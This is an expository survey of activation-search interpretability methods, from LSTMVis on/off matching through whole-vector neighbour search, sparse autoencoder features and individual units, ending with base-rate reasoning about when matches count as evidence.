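Strobelt and colleagues released LSTMVis with an online demonstration, and they report on its first 300 days in the journal version of their paper. The website had about 19,500 page views, but only around 10% of users tried the demonstration. Most of those who did used only the datasets shown in the introductory video. On the code-sharing site GitHub, about 400 people had starred the project and more than 95 had made copies to modify.

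The researchers consider this a reasonable level of interest for such a specialised tool. Interest continued for some years. By October 2024 the project had 1,211 stars and 254 copies, according to ecosyste.ms' *Visualization Toolbox for Long Short Term Memory networks (LSTMs)*, a page in an index of open-source software, although the code was last changed in November 2021. These figures don't measure how often a search led anyone to a correct conclusion about a network, and few of the people counted have published their results.

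The journal version also includes a case from genomics, in which the tool helped debug a model. People can debug a model without knowing what a unit represents, so this case tells us more about whether the display is useful than about what matches mean. Strobelt and colleagues cite a review by Ching and colleagues, *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine*, as a further sign of biomedical interest. The review doesn't apply LSTMVis, but mentions it in one sentence as a way to explore hidden states interactively.

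Two outside groups published searches. In *Predicting Process Behaviour using Deep Learning*, Evermann, Rehse and Fettke (2016) trained LSTMs on records of business processes, where each token is an event such as the submission of a loan application. In a network trained on loan records, they selected two consecutive events, the rejection of an application and the end of the case. The matches were other instances of the same two events, and they concluded that the unit they were examining "appears to represent" the end of rejected cases.

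Those matches don't show whether the unit represents the proposed meaning or simply responds to the two symbols, since every match contains both. The dataset has only 24 types of event, so exact repetitions are easy to find. Evermann and colleagues also observed some more informative cases, in which another event came between the rejection and the end but the activation pattern was the same. A unit that responded only to the two original symbols should have switched off at the event in the middle.

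The other group, Liu, Fella and Liao, looked for vague language in privacy policies. Their paper, *Modeling Language Vagueness in Privacy Policies using Deep Neural Networks* (2018), used 1,010 website policies with about 2.5 million tokens. Their network was built from gated recurrent units, a relative of the LSTM, and produced a vector of 200 numbers for each word. They trained it to predict the next word and to say whether the current word was on an expert-written list of 40 vague terms, and they weighted mistakes about vagueness twice as heavily as mistakes about the next word. This training pushed the network to encode which words were on the list. The open question was whether its vectors would also pick out vague phrases that the experts had not listed.

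When Liu and colleagues searched for "as needed", which is on the list, the matches included "as reasonably possible", "as reasonably practicable", "as described below" and "as set out in". For "under the same circumstances", they included "in any case", which is better evidence of shared meaning because it shares no words with the query. But the researchers picked the similar phrases in their table by hand, and they note that some results were not closely related to the query. They also chose not to run a quantitative evaluation, citing the lack of large, consistently labelled datasets of vague language.

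Their matches for "as needed" show why such an evaluation matters. "As reasonably practicable" is vague in much the same way as the query, but "as described below" and "as set out in" direct the reader to a specific passage elsewhere in the policy. All of these matches share the word "as" with the query.

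## What changes when the search compares whole vectors instead of on/off patterns?

LSTMVis reduces each activation to on or off and ranks results mainly by the units that the researcher's phrase selected. Later tools, several by the same researchers, dropped both steps. They use nearest-neighbour search, which takes the full vector of activations at one token and looks for the stored vectors closest to it.

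### Dot product and cosine similarity

There are two common measures of closeness. The dot product multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results:

u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d

It is high when the same units are strongly active in both vectors. Two negative activations also raise it, since their product is positive. But a vector with large values throughout has a high dot product with many others, whatever it represents. Cosine similarity corrects for this by dividing by the two vectors' lengths:

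cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the square root of the sum of u's squared coordinates. The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a layer has only two units, the query token has activations (0.9, 0.4), and the threshold for on/off matching is 0.3. Both units are then on. Three candidates score as follows:

| Candidate | Activations | Overlap | Dot product | Cosine |
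|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.4, 0.9) | 2 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| B | (0.9, 0.2) | 1 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| C | (1.5, 1.5) | 2 | 1.95 | 0.93 |

Overlap ranks B last because its second unit falls just short of the threshold. Cosine ranks B first because its activations are nearly the same as the query's. It ranks A last because the unit that is strong in the query is weak in A. The dot product ranks C first simply because its activations are larger.

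The measures in the table are related. If every activation were 1 or 0, the dot product would equal the overlap, and the cosine would be the overlap divided by √(|S1| × |S2|). Extra active units in a candidate therefore lower its cosine, much as they lower its Jaccard similarity, but don't affect the dot product.

Comparing single tokens also makes the search much smaller, because there is only one candidate per position in the corpus.

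### Tracing a translation error

*Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) applies this kind of search to translation models. The tool stores the states a model produces on 50,000 of its training sentences. It indexes them with Faiss, a software library for fast vector search, and retrieves the 20 stored states closest to any state the researcher selects.

Their main example is a German sentence about journeys that begin "when it gets dark in the streets". The model's English version ended "when it gets to the streets", with no translation of *dunkel* ("dark"). The error could have arisen at any of five stages, and the researchers checked them in order:

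1. The encoder turns each German word into a vector. The neighbours of the vector for *dunkel* were mostly other uses of that word or its variants, so the encoder seemed to have read it correctly.
2. The decoder produces a vector for each English word written so far. The states at "gets" and "streets" lay close together and shared neighbours. In the training sentences, the words that came next after those neighbours included "dark", "darker" and "darkness". The decoder was therefore in a state that usually leads to the right word, which made it an unlikely cause.
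3. Attention links each English position to the relevant German words. The link to *dunkel* was strong at the point where "dark" should have appeared.
4. The prediction step gives each possible next word a probability. It rated "to" slightly above "dark".
5. Beam search keeps a small number of partial translations and discards the rest. It had never considered a version with "dark".

Strobelt and colleagues concluded that the beam was too narrow. When they forced the model to write "dark" at that point, it completed the sentence correctly, but running the search with a wider beam would have tested their diagnosis more directly. The prediction step also contributed to the error by ranking the wrong word first.

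The neighbours were useful here because the researchers wanted to know whether the decoder's state as a whole made it ready to produce "dark", not which units were responsible. In another example, the neighbours of the decoder state at "he" came just before forms of the verb "speak", which was also the next word in the translation. A decoder state may resemble others because of the word to come, so a researcher who looks only at the highlighted words could misread the list.

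Strobelt and colleagues also tried showing the activations of individual units as line charts, as LSTMVis does, but the domain scientists they consulted rejected these as too noisy. The designers then tried a small histogram of how close each state's neighbours were, but it varied little from word to word and did not help anyone form hypotheses.

### Searching BERT's layers and attention heads

*exBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2019) extended the search to transformers. Its example model is BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. exBERT compares a token's vector with those in an annotated corpus, *The Wizard of Oz*, and displays the 50 tokens whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity. It also summarizes the matches by counting their annotations, such as parts of speech.

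The researchers hid the word "escape" in a sentence about a girl who "ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city", and searched with each layer's vector at the hidden position. In the first layer, the matches were mostly punctuation and determiners, which are common in any text. Some verbs appeared at layer 5, and verbs dominated at layer 6. By the last layer the matches were verbs, and the model's guesses for the hidden word included "pass", "see" and "hear".

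In the published version, Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2020) place the change later, with no sign of verbs at layer 6 and a clear verb pattern by layer 9. Numbering may explain part of the difference, since layers start at 0 in the earlier paper and appear to start at 1 in the later one. In both versions, information about the missing word's part of speech builds up across the layers.

exBERT can also search by attention head. Each layer of this BERT model has 12 heads, and each head gathers information from other tokens according to its own set of weights. The tool scales each head's output to length 1 and joins the 12 outputs into one long vector. To search with only some heads, it sets the others to zero in the query. All the stored vectors have the same length, √12, so the ranking depends only on the average cosine similarity of the chosen heads.

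With all heads selected at layer 5, Hoover and colleagues found that most matches were verbs, although this was not yet clear from the token's own vector. In 18 of the 50 matches, the word that received the most attention was the verb's direct object, as "din" is for "escape". No single head accounted for this pattern. Selecting the six heads that attended most to "din" mostly returned objects of prepositions instead, while selecting heads 6 and 9 returned direct objects and some determiners.

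This is weak evidence that those two heads detect direct objects. Twelve heads can form 66 pairs, or 4,095 combinations of any size, and the researchers do not report how many they tried. Many verbs have direct objects, so 18 in 50 would be more informative if compared with the rate for verbs chosen at random from the book.

Another search, for a head in an early layer, started from the word "of". In all 50 matches, the head attended most to the next word. The matches also tended to be prepositions, often followed by a possessive such as "her". The search did not use word positions, so it did not force the matches to agree on them. But it selected those 50 because the head's output there resembled its output at "of". Testing whether the head always attends most to the next word would require tokens chosen without regard to similarity. Hoover and colleagues likewise note that a few neighbours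 of one token may not show how a head behaves overall.

### Searching for a sequence of states

A nearest-neighbour list is based on the vector at a single token, but many properties of text span several words. In *DeepSeer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) addressed this for recurrent networks that classify text. They recorded the hidden state after every token of the training data, compressed the vectors with PCA, and grouped them into clusters (40 in their user study) with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped distributions. Each sentence then becomes a sequence of cluster numbers, and a researcher can search for other sentences that contain the same cluster or follow the same sequence.

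In a network trained only to separate toxic comments from others, the word "hypocrisy", which the tokenizer splits into three pieces, followed the sequence 13, 9, 9. So did "suck it up" in 12 training sentences, "ignorant of" in six, and "suck and blow" in four. "Hypocrisy" and "ignorant of" share no words and differ in grammar, so the sequence seems to capture something closer to hostility, as one would expect from the network's training.

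Clustering discards a lot of information, so Wang and colleagues checked how often a model built from the clusters made the same prediction as the original network. The two agreed on 99%, 97% and 85% of test examples on three tasks. The clusters therefore kept most of the information relevant to the label, although they may have lost distinctions that did not affect it, such as grammatical ones.

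In a study with 28 graduate students, those using DeepSeer gave reasonable explanations for an average of 4.3 out of five errors, compared with 1.9 for those using LIME. LIME estimates which words affected a prediction without looking inside the network. DeepSeer also showed the network's running prediction after each word, which all its users found helpful, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from searching by sequence. Wang and colleagues wanted to compare DeepSeer with a tool made for recurrent networks, but LSTMVis no longer ran with current software.

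Clustering can also restore multi-word spans to transformer searches. Berger (2020), in *Visually Analyzing Contextualized Embeddings*, sorted BERT's word vectors into 50 clusters and joined neighbouring words from the same cluster into phrases. Some clusters produced multi-word time expressions. This method derives phrase boundaries from the model's vectors, but it merges adjacent phrases from the same cluster into one.

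### What whole-vector search gains and loses

Comparing whole vectors removes the need to set a threshold, so a unit at 0.29 counts almost as much as one at 0.31. Negative activations also contribute without the splitting step that LSTMVis needs. The search works even when a property is spread thinly over hundreds of units, none of which would pass a threshold.

A whole-vector search compares the activations of all the units in a layer, so it may not reveal what a particular group of units represents. Suppose 12 of a layer's 650 units track noun phrases, and a researcher searches for states similar to the one at "prince" in "a little prince". The other 638 units also affect the similarity. The nearest neighbours could be words about royalty, words near the end of a sentence, or other nouns, depending on which property involves the largest activations. The results may not include noun phrases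 even if the 12 units track them perfectly.

A search can drop the threshold and still select units, as exBERT's search by head does. A researcher could similarly compute the dot product over just the units in S1 and keep their magnitudes. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) instead keeps the on/off values and uses every unit. It ranks training examples by the share of hidden units whose state matches their state for a given input. A unit that is off for both inputs counts as agreement in this ranking, whereas in LSTMVis it adds nothing to the overlap.

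The loss of spans is harder to fix. A search with the state at "prince" may find other positions with a similar history, because the state carries information about earlier words. But the search does not require any unit to have come on at "a", stayed on at "little" and gone off after "prince". An LSTMVis query can require all three, so it tests a claim about phrases much more strictly.

Comparing magnitudes can also be misleading. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found in *All Bark and No Bite* that one to five units often dominate cosine similarity in the later layers of transformers. In the last layer of XLNet, one unit averaged 180, while the other 767 averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If that unit stayed near its average, two vectors would have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 even if their other units had nothing in common.

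A large constant would raise all the scores without changing the ranking much. To check whether the ranking was affected, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dominant unit and compared the similarities of the same token pairs before and after. In layer 11 of BERT, the new values explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones. Which pairs counted as similar had therefore depended largely on a single unit out of 768. exBERT used plain cosine similarity on BERT, so its results for the last layers may have the same problem.

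The dominant units were not the ones that mattered most to the model's predictions when Timkey and van Schijndel set units to zero one at a time. Their remedy is to standardise each unit before comparing vectors, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

z = (h − μ) / σ

On/off matching crudely limits the influence of large activations, since a unit with an activation of 180 adds no more to the overlap than a unit with an activation of 0.4.

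Closeness between two states is also a measure that researchers apply, and it may not correspond to anything the model uses. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) points out that a language model predicts a word by comparing the current context with the words in its vocabulary, not with other contexts.

### Comparable tools today

Researchers still use the kind of search found in Seq2Seq-Vis, exBERT and DeepSeer, which were built for an earlier generation of models. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that read both images and text. Such a model divides an image into patches and converts each patch into a vector, which its language component processes like a word. LatentLens compares these vectors with stored vectors for words in about three million image captions. For a patch showing part of a church tower, for example, it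 returns the word "clocks" in a caption about a large tower.

Across 15 models, an average of 68% of image patches had at least one fitting word among their five nearest neighbours, according to an AI judge that agreed substantially with human raters. Two older methods, which compare patches only with the model's vocabulary, reached 32% and 24%. This standard is fairly generous, because a word also counts if it describes something elsewhere in the image.

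Some models initially scored much lower. In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues traced the low scores of three of them to "hub neighbours", a few stored vectors that were closest to most patches whatever the image showed. Standardising each unit removed the hubs, and roughly 50–80% of patches were then interpretable in every layer. Two of the three models had previously averaged 33–35%.

LatentLens is available as an online demonstration and a software package. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) uses it to test whether a model's states for spoken words resemble its states for written ones. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) rebuilt LatentLens for four models and found that the paper's own method, which does not rely on neighbours, scored as well as LatentLens or better.

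*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) presents HARP, which has an AI agent search 26 million stored vectors, each kept with the text around its token. To keep generic neighbours out of the results, HARP subtracts the average vector, removes the ten directions along which the stored vectors vary most, and can skip matches on punctuation and common function words.

HARP also has a way to separate the properties mixed together in one state. When the agent sees a common theme in the neighbours, it averages their vectors and scales the result to length 1, giving a direction u. It then removes that direction from the original vector a:

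a′ = a − (a · u)u

If a search with a′ no longer returns the theme, the agent records that theme and looks for the next one. A state from a passage about music might yield song lyrics first and chart positions later. The procedure still identifies directions across the whole layer, so it does not show what any particular group of units does.

To test HARP against known answers, the researchers used 20 versions of a language model, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. After a single search on one activation vector, the agent named the word or something closely related, such as "music" for "song", in 73% of attempts. A language model trained to answer questions about activations did so in 80%. Balasubramanian and Feizi take this as a sign that the stored examples can provide much of what such training does.

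## Can on/off matching be applied to today's large language models?

A researcher can run the LSTMVis search on any layer of a large language model, but the matches may not be informative. The search works best when a modest number of identifiable units represent the property being studied, and for several years most interpretability researchers thought that individual units in language models responded to too many unrelated properties for that.

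Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. In the best-known example, one unit in an image network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) described this problem in terms that much later work adopted, and had a rater score units in a small language model for how clear their meaning was. Cammarata recalls that the median unit scored 0 out of 14.

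A search with one such unit would return passages that have little in common. A group of units whose other meanings differ can still single out noun phrases, but less well when only some of the units match. If S1 has four units, a passage that triggers the other meanings of two of them has an overlap of 2, the same as a noun phrase that turns on only two of the four.

Attention creates another difficulty because a transformer can store information at one token and retrieve it later, so no unit has to stay on in between. A unit that matters for noun phrases might therefore be on only at "a" or only at "prince", and the rule that units must stay on throughout the phrase would exclude it.

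### Replacing units with sparse features

The usual remedy for polysemantic units is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a longer list of features. For an activation vector x at one token, it computes:

a = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂a + b₂

The first line produces the feature activations a. In the simplest designs, the function σ sets negative values to zero. Another common design keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The second line uses the features to build x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts the weights to make x̂ close to x while keeping few features active. Researchers hope that each feature then corresponds to one recognisable property. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) showed that this works on a commercial model, extracting up to 34 million features from a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet.

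Sparse features suit on/off matching because most of them are exactly zero at most tokens. A feature can count as on when its activation is above zero, so the researcher does not have to choose a threshold. The researcher also does not need to split units into positive and negative parts, because feature activations in these designs are never negative.

### Searching with an index of features

The definition of the query set hardly changes. With aⱼ(t) for the activation of feature j at token t, and a query span from token p to token q:

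S1 = {j : aⱼ(t) > 0 for all t from p to q}

"Off before" requires aⱼ(p − 1) = 0, and "off after" requires aⱼ(q + 1) = 0. The candidate set S2 applies the same conditions to a span elsewhere in the corpus.

The storage changes more. With 65,536 features, a full table of activations for a million tokens would take up 262 gigabytes at four bytes per number. If only 32 features are on at each token, almost all of that table is zeros. An index that lists, for each feature, the positions where it is on needs only 32 million entries, an average of 488 per feature. The search can then run as follows:

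1. Look up the positions of each feature in S1 and join consecutive positions into runs.
2. Count how many features from S1 are on at each token, and keep the stretches where the count reaches a chosen minimum.
3. For each span inside those stretches, find the features that are on at all of its tokens. This step needs a second list, ordered by token, that gives every feature on at each position.
4. Apply the boundary conditions to obtain S2.
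5. Rank the spans by the same three criteria as LSTMVis.

A query with six features would read about 2,900 index entries in the first step, however many features the autoencoder has.

Suppose "a little prince" occupies positions 101 to 103 and S1 contains features 7 and 3051, with these runs in the index:

| Feature | Positions where it is on |
|---|---|
| 7 | 101–103, 240–242, 515–516 |
| 3051 | 101–103, 241–244 |

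Outside the query, the features are on together only at positions 241 and 242. Without boundary conditions, that two-token span has an overlap of 2. Requiring "off before" lowers the overlap to 1, because feature 7 is already on at position 240. No other span has a higher overlap, so a phrase in which the two features start one token apart never counts as a full match.

Chance matches are much less of a problem with these features than with ordinary units. In the earlier example, about 24 of 650 units stayed on through any three-word phrase by chance. If a random 32 of 65,536 features were on at each token, the expected number staying on through three tokens would be about 0.000008. A feature that stays on through a phrase is therefore almost certainly responding to something, though perhaps not to the proposed property.

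Because SAE features are sparse, S1 may be very small or empty. If it contains two features, the overlap can only be 0, 1 or 2, and tie-breaks decide most of the ranking. SAE features can also stay off where they should be on. In feature absorption, a general feature stays off in cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a noun-phrase feature might be off at "prince" because a royalty feature covers that word, and the noun-phrase feature would then drop out of S1.

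A researcher could allow for gaps by requiring a feature to be on for most of the span's tokens, or for at least one. Under the one-token rule, extending a span can add features to its set but not remove them, so overlap favours long spans, whereas in the original search it favoured short ones. Jaccard similarity then has an advantage over overlap, because the unrelated features that a long span collects enlarge the union and lower its score.

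### Matching whole documents

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the one-token rule to whole documents. They run each document through Llama 3.3 70B, apply an SAE with 65,536 features to layer 50, and keep each feature's highest activation in the document. They then convert these values to on or off, compute the Jaccard similarity of every pair of documents, and use the similarities to cluster the documents. Their method uses no spans within a document and no boundary conditions, so it reproduces only part of the LSTMVis procedure.

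This approach still lets researchers choose which features to compare. Each feature has a short label, which a language model wrote after comparing passages where the feature is on with passages where it is off. Jiang and colleagues can therefore restrict the comparison to features whose labels resemble a given phrase. They grouped 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems using only the 500 features with labels closest to "step by step reasoning". One group contained solutions that used words like "first" and "then", another contained solutions that relied on "so" and "since", and a third contained solutions that went straight through the calculations. Clustering ordinary text embeddings, which represent each document as one dense vector, sorted the same solutions by subject, such as shopping or travel times.

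To check that the groups were recognisable, the researchers gave a language model only the groups' descriptions and asked it to assign each solution to one of them. The model put between 55% and 75% of the solutions into the right feature-based group. For the embedding-based groups, the figures were 42%, 94% and 98%. Selecting features produced a grouping that the embeddings missed, but grouping by subject matter mostly gave clearer boundaries. In a separate test on 960 synthetic news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style, selecting features recovered each of these properties more precisely than the alternatives did.

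Jiang and colleagues also tested retrieval by property, using six collections of 10,000 texts with 30 to 50 queries each. Here they kept the activation magnitudes, scoring each document by a weighted sum of the activations of features whose labels fit the query. This method generally matched or beat text embeddings and keyword search, especially on chat responses and other text similar to the SAE's training data. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an embedding search returned a text about such loops, while the feature search returned a text stuck in one, repeating "de la peur et".

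These results show that features can be useful for studying texts. They are much weaker evidence about what the features represent, because the method uses the features' labels to describe documents, largely without testing them. Llama only processes the documents, which can come from any source. For instance, the finding that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often than other models is about Grok-4's answers, not Llama's features.

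The labels are not always reliable enough to use without checking. Jiang and colleagues compared ordinary chat responses with versions rewritten in a known tone, and looked for the features whose frequency changed most. For a casual tone, they found a feature labelled as casual slang, but for an organised tone they found one labelled "Q/A transition points in educational content", and for an imaginative tone, one about groups gathering to share stories. A researcher could also start from a feature's label and use the same data to test it. A feature for casual slang should come on in the casual versions and stay off in the originals.

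*ISBC* (Iacus and Qi, 2026) compresses documents much further, into between 8 and 32 on/off values learned from each document's embedding. It matches documents either by "conjunction", which requires chosen values to be on and ignores the others, or by "profile", which requires every value to agree. Matching by conjunction resembles requiring full overlap in LSTMVis. With 16 values for each of 127,600 news items, matching by profile split the collection into 12,174 groups. The largest group contained about 1% of the items, and 4,445 groups contained only one item.

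Two texts would almost never match on all of tens of thousands of features, so a search has to accept partial matches. We can learn little else about testing units from Iacus and Qi's method, because its on/off values are not units that the original model computes with. The method learns these values to summarise a collection of documents, and their meaning depends on that collection.

### Testing descriptions by prediction

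Researchers usually test what an SAE feature represents with a method that could be called explain-and-score. A language model reads passages in which the feature is on and writes a description of the feature. A language model then uses only that description to predict where the feature is on in other passages. If the predictions are accurate, the description has captured something about the feature.

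The predictions can take several forms. In detection, the model predicts whether the feature is on anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the feature is on at a highlighted token. In simulation, it predicts the activation at every token, which comes closest of the three to predicting a full pattern across a span.

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, used detection and fuzzing to score 400 features, 100 from each of four layers. For each feature, Llama 3.1 read 40 passages in which the feature was on, drawn from across its range of activations, and wrote a description. It then classified 50 new passages in which the feature was on and 50 random passages in which it was off. They report the F₁ score:

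F₁ = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of active cases that the model identified, FP the number of inactive cases that it labeled as active, and FN the number of active cases that it missed. If it identified 40 of the 50 active passages and labeled 10 inactive ones as active, F₁ would be 80/100, or 0.8.

Unlike a list of matches, this procedure uses passages in which the feature is off, but the test is easy if those passages are random. Quirke and colleagues examined a feature with perfect scores whose description was about the verb "search" and its variants. The feature was on at many words related to searching but off at other occurrences of the same words, sometimes in the same passage. Random text seldom mentions searching, so these exceptions hardly affected the score. They suggest that off-passages should be as similar as possible to the on-passages. The passages used to write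 a description also matter, because explanations of a unit can change with the dataset, as Shone and Dunlap note.

### What is lost without magnitudes

Treating every activation above zero as on assumes that weak activations mean the same as strong ones. Quirke and colleagues give a counterexample from a small language model, SmolLM2-135M. One feature's activations in the top 70% of its range occurred inside Python documentation strings, while those in the bottom 30% occurred in a wide variety of other contexts. A search that counted all of these as on would mix Python documentation with unrelated text, which is the problem SAE features were supposed to solve.

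Quirke and colleagues tried to remove the problem during training by forcing every feature to be either 0 or 1. Most of their experiments used a close relative of the SAE called a transcoder, which predicts the output of a feed-forward layer from its input. Averaged over features, the binary versions had fuzzing scores at least as high as the ordinary versions at every layer and sparsity level tested. However, the binary versions approximated the original model less accurately, and some of their features were on extremely often. One was on at more than half of all tokens, and the researchers could find no meaning for it. In the ordinary version of the same layer, no feature was on at more than 10% of tokens.

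The result changed when each feature's score was weighted by how often the feature is on. The binary versions of the small model then often scored lower than the ordinary ones. Suppose, for example, that 99 features score 0.9 and are each on at 0.1% of tokens, while one feature scores 0.4 and is on at half of them. The plain average is about 0.90, but the weighted average is about 0.48 because the low-scoring feature accounts for most of the activity.

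Quirke and colleagues suggest that the information usually held in weak activations had moved into the very frequent features. They do not recommend binary versions for most purposes, but some of their results favour them. In a single training run on a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the binary version still had the higher fuzzing score after weighting, 0.80 against 0.66. On SmolLM2-135M, the researchers also trained simple classifiers to recognise known concepts from a few features, and the binary version did better at three of the four layers tested. On/off values can therefore be enough to recognise a concept, even if they cannot reconstruct everything the model computes.

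On/off matching is a smaller change than binary training because the search can use an ordinary SAE and ignore the magnitudes afterwards. It therefore doesn't create features that are on at half of all tokens. Weak activations are still a problem, and a threshold of zero is a poor choice for a feature like the one for Python documentation. A researcher could set a higher threshold for each feature, at the point below which its examples have nothing in common, but sparse features had seemed to make choosing a threshold unnecessary.

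Very frequent features need separate treatment. A feature that is on at a random half of tokens would be on throughout an eighth of all three-word phrases, and each time it would add as much to the overlap as a feature that is almost never on. The search could instead weight each shared feature by log₂(1/f), where f is the fraction of tokens at which it is on. The frequent feature would then have a weight of 1, and a feature that is on at 0.1% of tokens would have a weight of about 10. Search engines use a similar weighting to stop common words from dominating their results.

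### The renewed case for ordinary units

Features belong to the SAE, so a search over features tests the model's own units only indirectly. SAEs also reconstruct the model's activations imperfectly, which Arora and colleagues cite, along with feature absorption, as a reason to return to units. Researchers can browse units on Neuronpedia, whose blog, *The Residual Stream* (2026), announced in November that the site now covers 8.6 million units from nine models.

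Arora and colleagues tested whether a small set of units could account for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the next word should be "have", not "has". They estimated how much each unit contributed to the model's preference for the correct verb, kept the units with the largest contributions, and set all the others to their average values. About 200 units inside the feed-forward layers were enough to preserve nearly all of the preference, and setting only those units to their averages removed nearly all of it.

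The result depended heavily on where the researchers measured the activations. A feed-forward layer first computes a long list of activations and then mixes them into a shorter output vector. In a first comparison, which used an older method of estimating contributions, the activations before mixing gave sets about 100 times smaller than the output coordinates did. A researcher who wants to match on raw units would therefore need to record the activations inside the layer. Sets like these could also serve as S1, so that the search starts from units known to affect a prediction. But even a small set may be hard to interpret, because two hundred units might jointly determine the verb while many of them also respond to unrelated text.

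Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that treated each unit's positive and negative activations as two "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata attributes much of what looks like a mixture of meanings to gradual growth during training. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A reader who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" might call the unit polysemantic, but a search that matched "diy" with "do it yourself" would help show the connection.

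Cammarata says that the 90% figure depends on how far down the range of activations one looks and on what counts as one job. A unit for the *Titanic*, for example, responds more weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. A search with a high threshold would return passages about the ship, while a low threshold would return a loose collection of maritime and industrial history. Cammarata is also wary of applying one standard to all units, which would be an argument against LSTMVis's single threshold.

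The companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) offers some guidance on where to set the threshold. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most of a unit's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Those percentiles could serve as thresholds for "on", with separate entries for the high and low poles.

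Under that rule, each pole is on at 3% of tokens. In a layer with 10,000 units, and so 20,000 poles, about 0.5 poles would stay on through a three-word phrase by chance. As with the top-5% rule, the drawback is that no single pole could cover a property as common as being inside a noun phrase. The hypothesis would have to be about a family of units, each responding to some kinds of noun phrase, and a search from one phrase would find only the members that respond to it.

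Tigges and colleagues also applied explain-and-score testing to units. Their descriptions predicted whether a unit would be on in a passage with 95% accuracy, but they compared against random text, so the score may hide exceptions like those of the "search" feature. In their more demanding simulation test, token-by-token predictions of a unit's strong activations undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the unit. The researchers still describe some units as genuinely polysemantic.

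Shone and Dunlap give another reason why matches may look unrelated even when a unit's role is simple. One unit in Llama 3.1 8B is active for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", but a list of matching passages would make the unit look polysemantic, and an automated description of what activates it does not mention the name. A search on raw units should therefore show the matching text alongside what each unit adds to the model's output. It should also keep the sign of the activation, because this unit adds "John" when its activation is negative.

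Some evidence suggests that selected units work as detectors. Shone and Dunlap chose units by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, then used them to find harmful text. The units generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So selecting a few units can be more useful than comparing whole texts, even when the units are imperfect.

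The companion paper's sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to the case for ordinary units, measured 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Within each family of dense models (those without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their units at each token to keep the rise in prediction error within 2.9%, but the number of units they needed still grew. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

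These counts limit what a successful search could establish. Even if a dozen units tracked noun phrases perfectly, they would be a tiny part of the 286,000 that the largest Gemma 3 model needs at a token, and much of the model's processing of noun phrases could take place elsewhere. The counts do not show whether individual units are readable, and inneratom-ai plans a separate study of Cammarata's 90% figure.

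Mixture-of-experts models raise a further problem for matching. In two of them, inneratom-ai found that units looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router had sent to their expert. When a standard clustering method sorted the same tokens instead, the units looked almost as selective, so a good deal of the selectivity came from how the tokens were sorted. A unit also has no activation on tokens sent to other experts, so it cannot stay on through a phrase whose words go to different experts. A search for units that stay on would favour phrases that the router keeps together, and some of what the matches had in common would reflect the routing.

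## When do the matches count as evidence for a proposed meaning?

The top 50 matches support the claim that the units represent noun phrases only if noun phrases are more common among the matches than among similar spans elsewhere in the corpus, and the units are on in most noun phrases, including the thousands outside the top 50. Finding that 45 of the 50 matches are noun phrases does not, on its own, establish either condition.

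### The base rate

If 30% of comparable spans in the corpus are noun phrases, 50 spans picked at random would include about 15, and a list with 45 could hardly arise by luck. If 85% are noun phrases, a random 50 would include 42.5 on average, so 45 is unremarkable. For n independent spans and a base rate b, the probability of exactly k noun phrases is:

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × bᵏ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

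With b = 0.85, the probabilities for 45 to 50 add up to about 0.22, so a random draw would do at least as well more than one time in five.

The hard part is deciding which spans are comparable. They should at least have the same lengths as the matches. Suppose the matches are all three words long and begin with "a" or "the". Such spans are noun phrases much more often than three-word spans in general, so the base rate for the same search could be 30% or 85%, depending on the comparison. The researcher also has to decide whether a fragment such as "old king" counts as a noun phrase, and apply the same rule to the matches and the comparison spans. Strobelt and colleagues give no counts for the noun-phrase matches they describe, so nobody can do this calculation for those matches.

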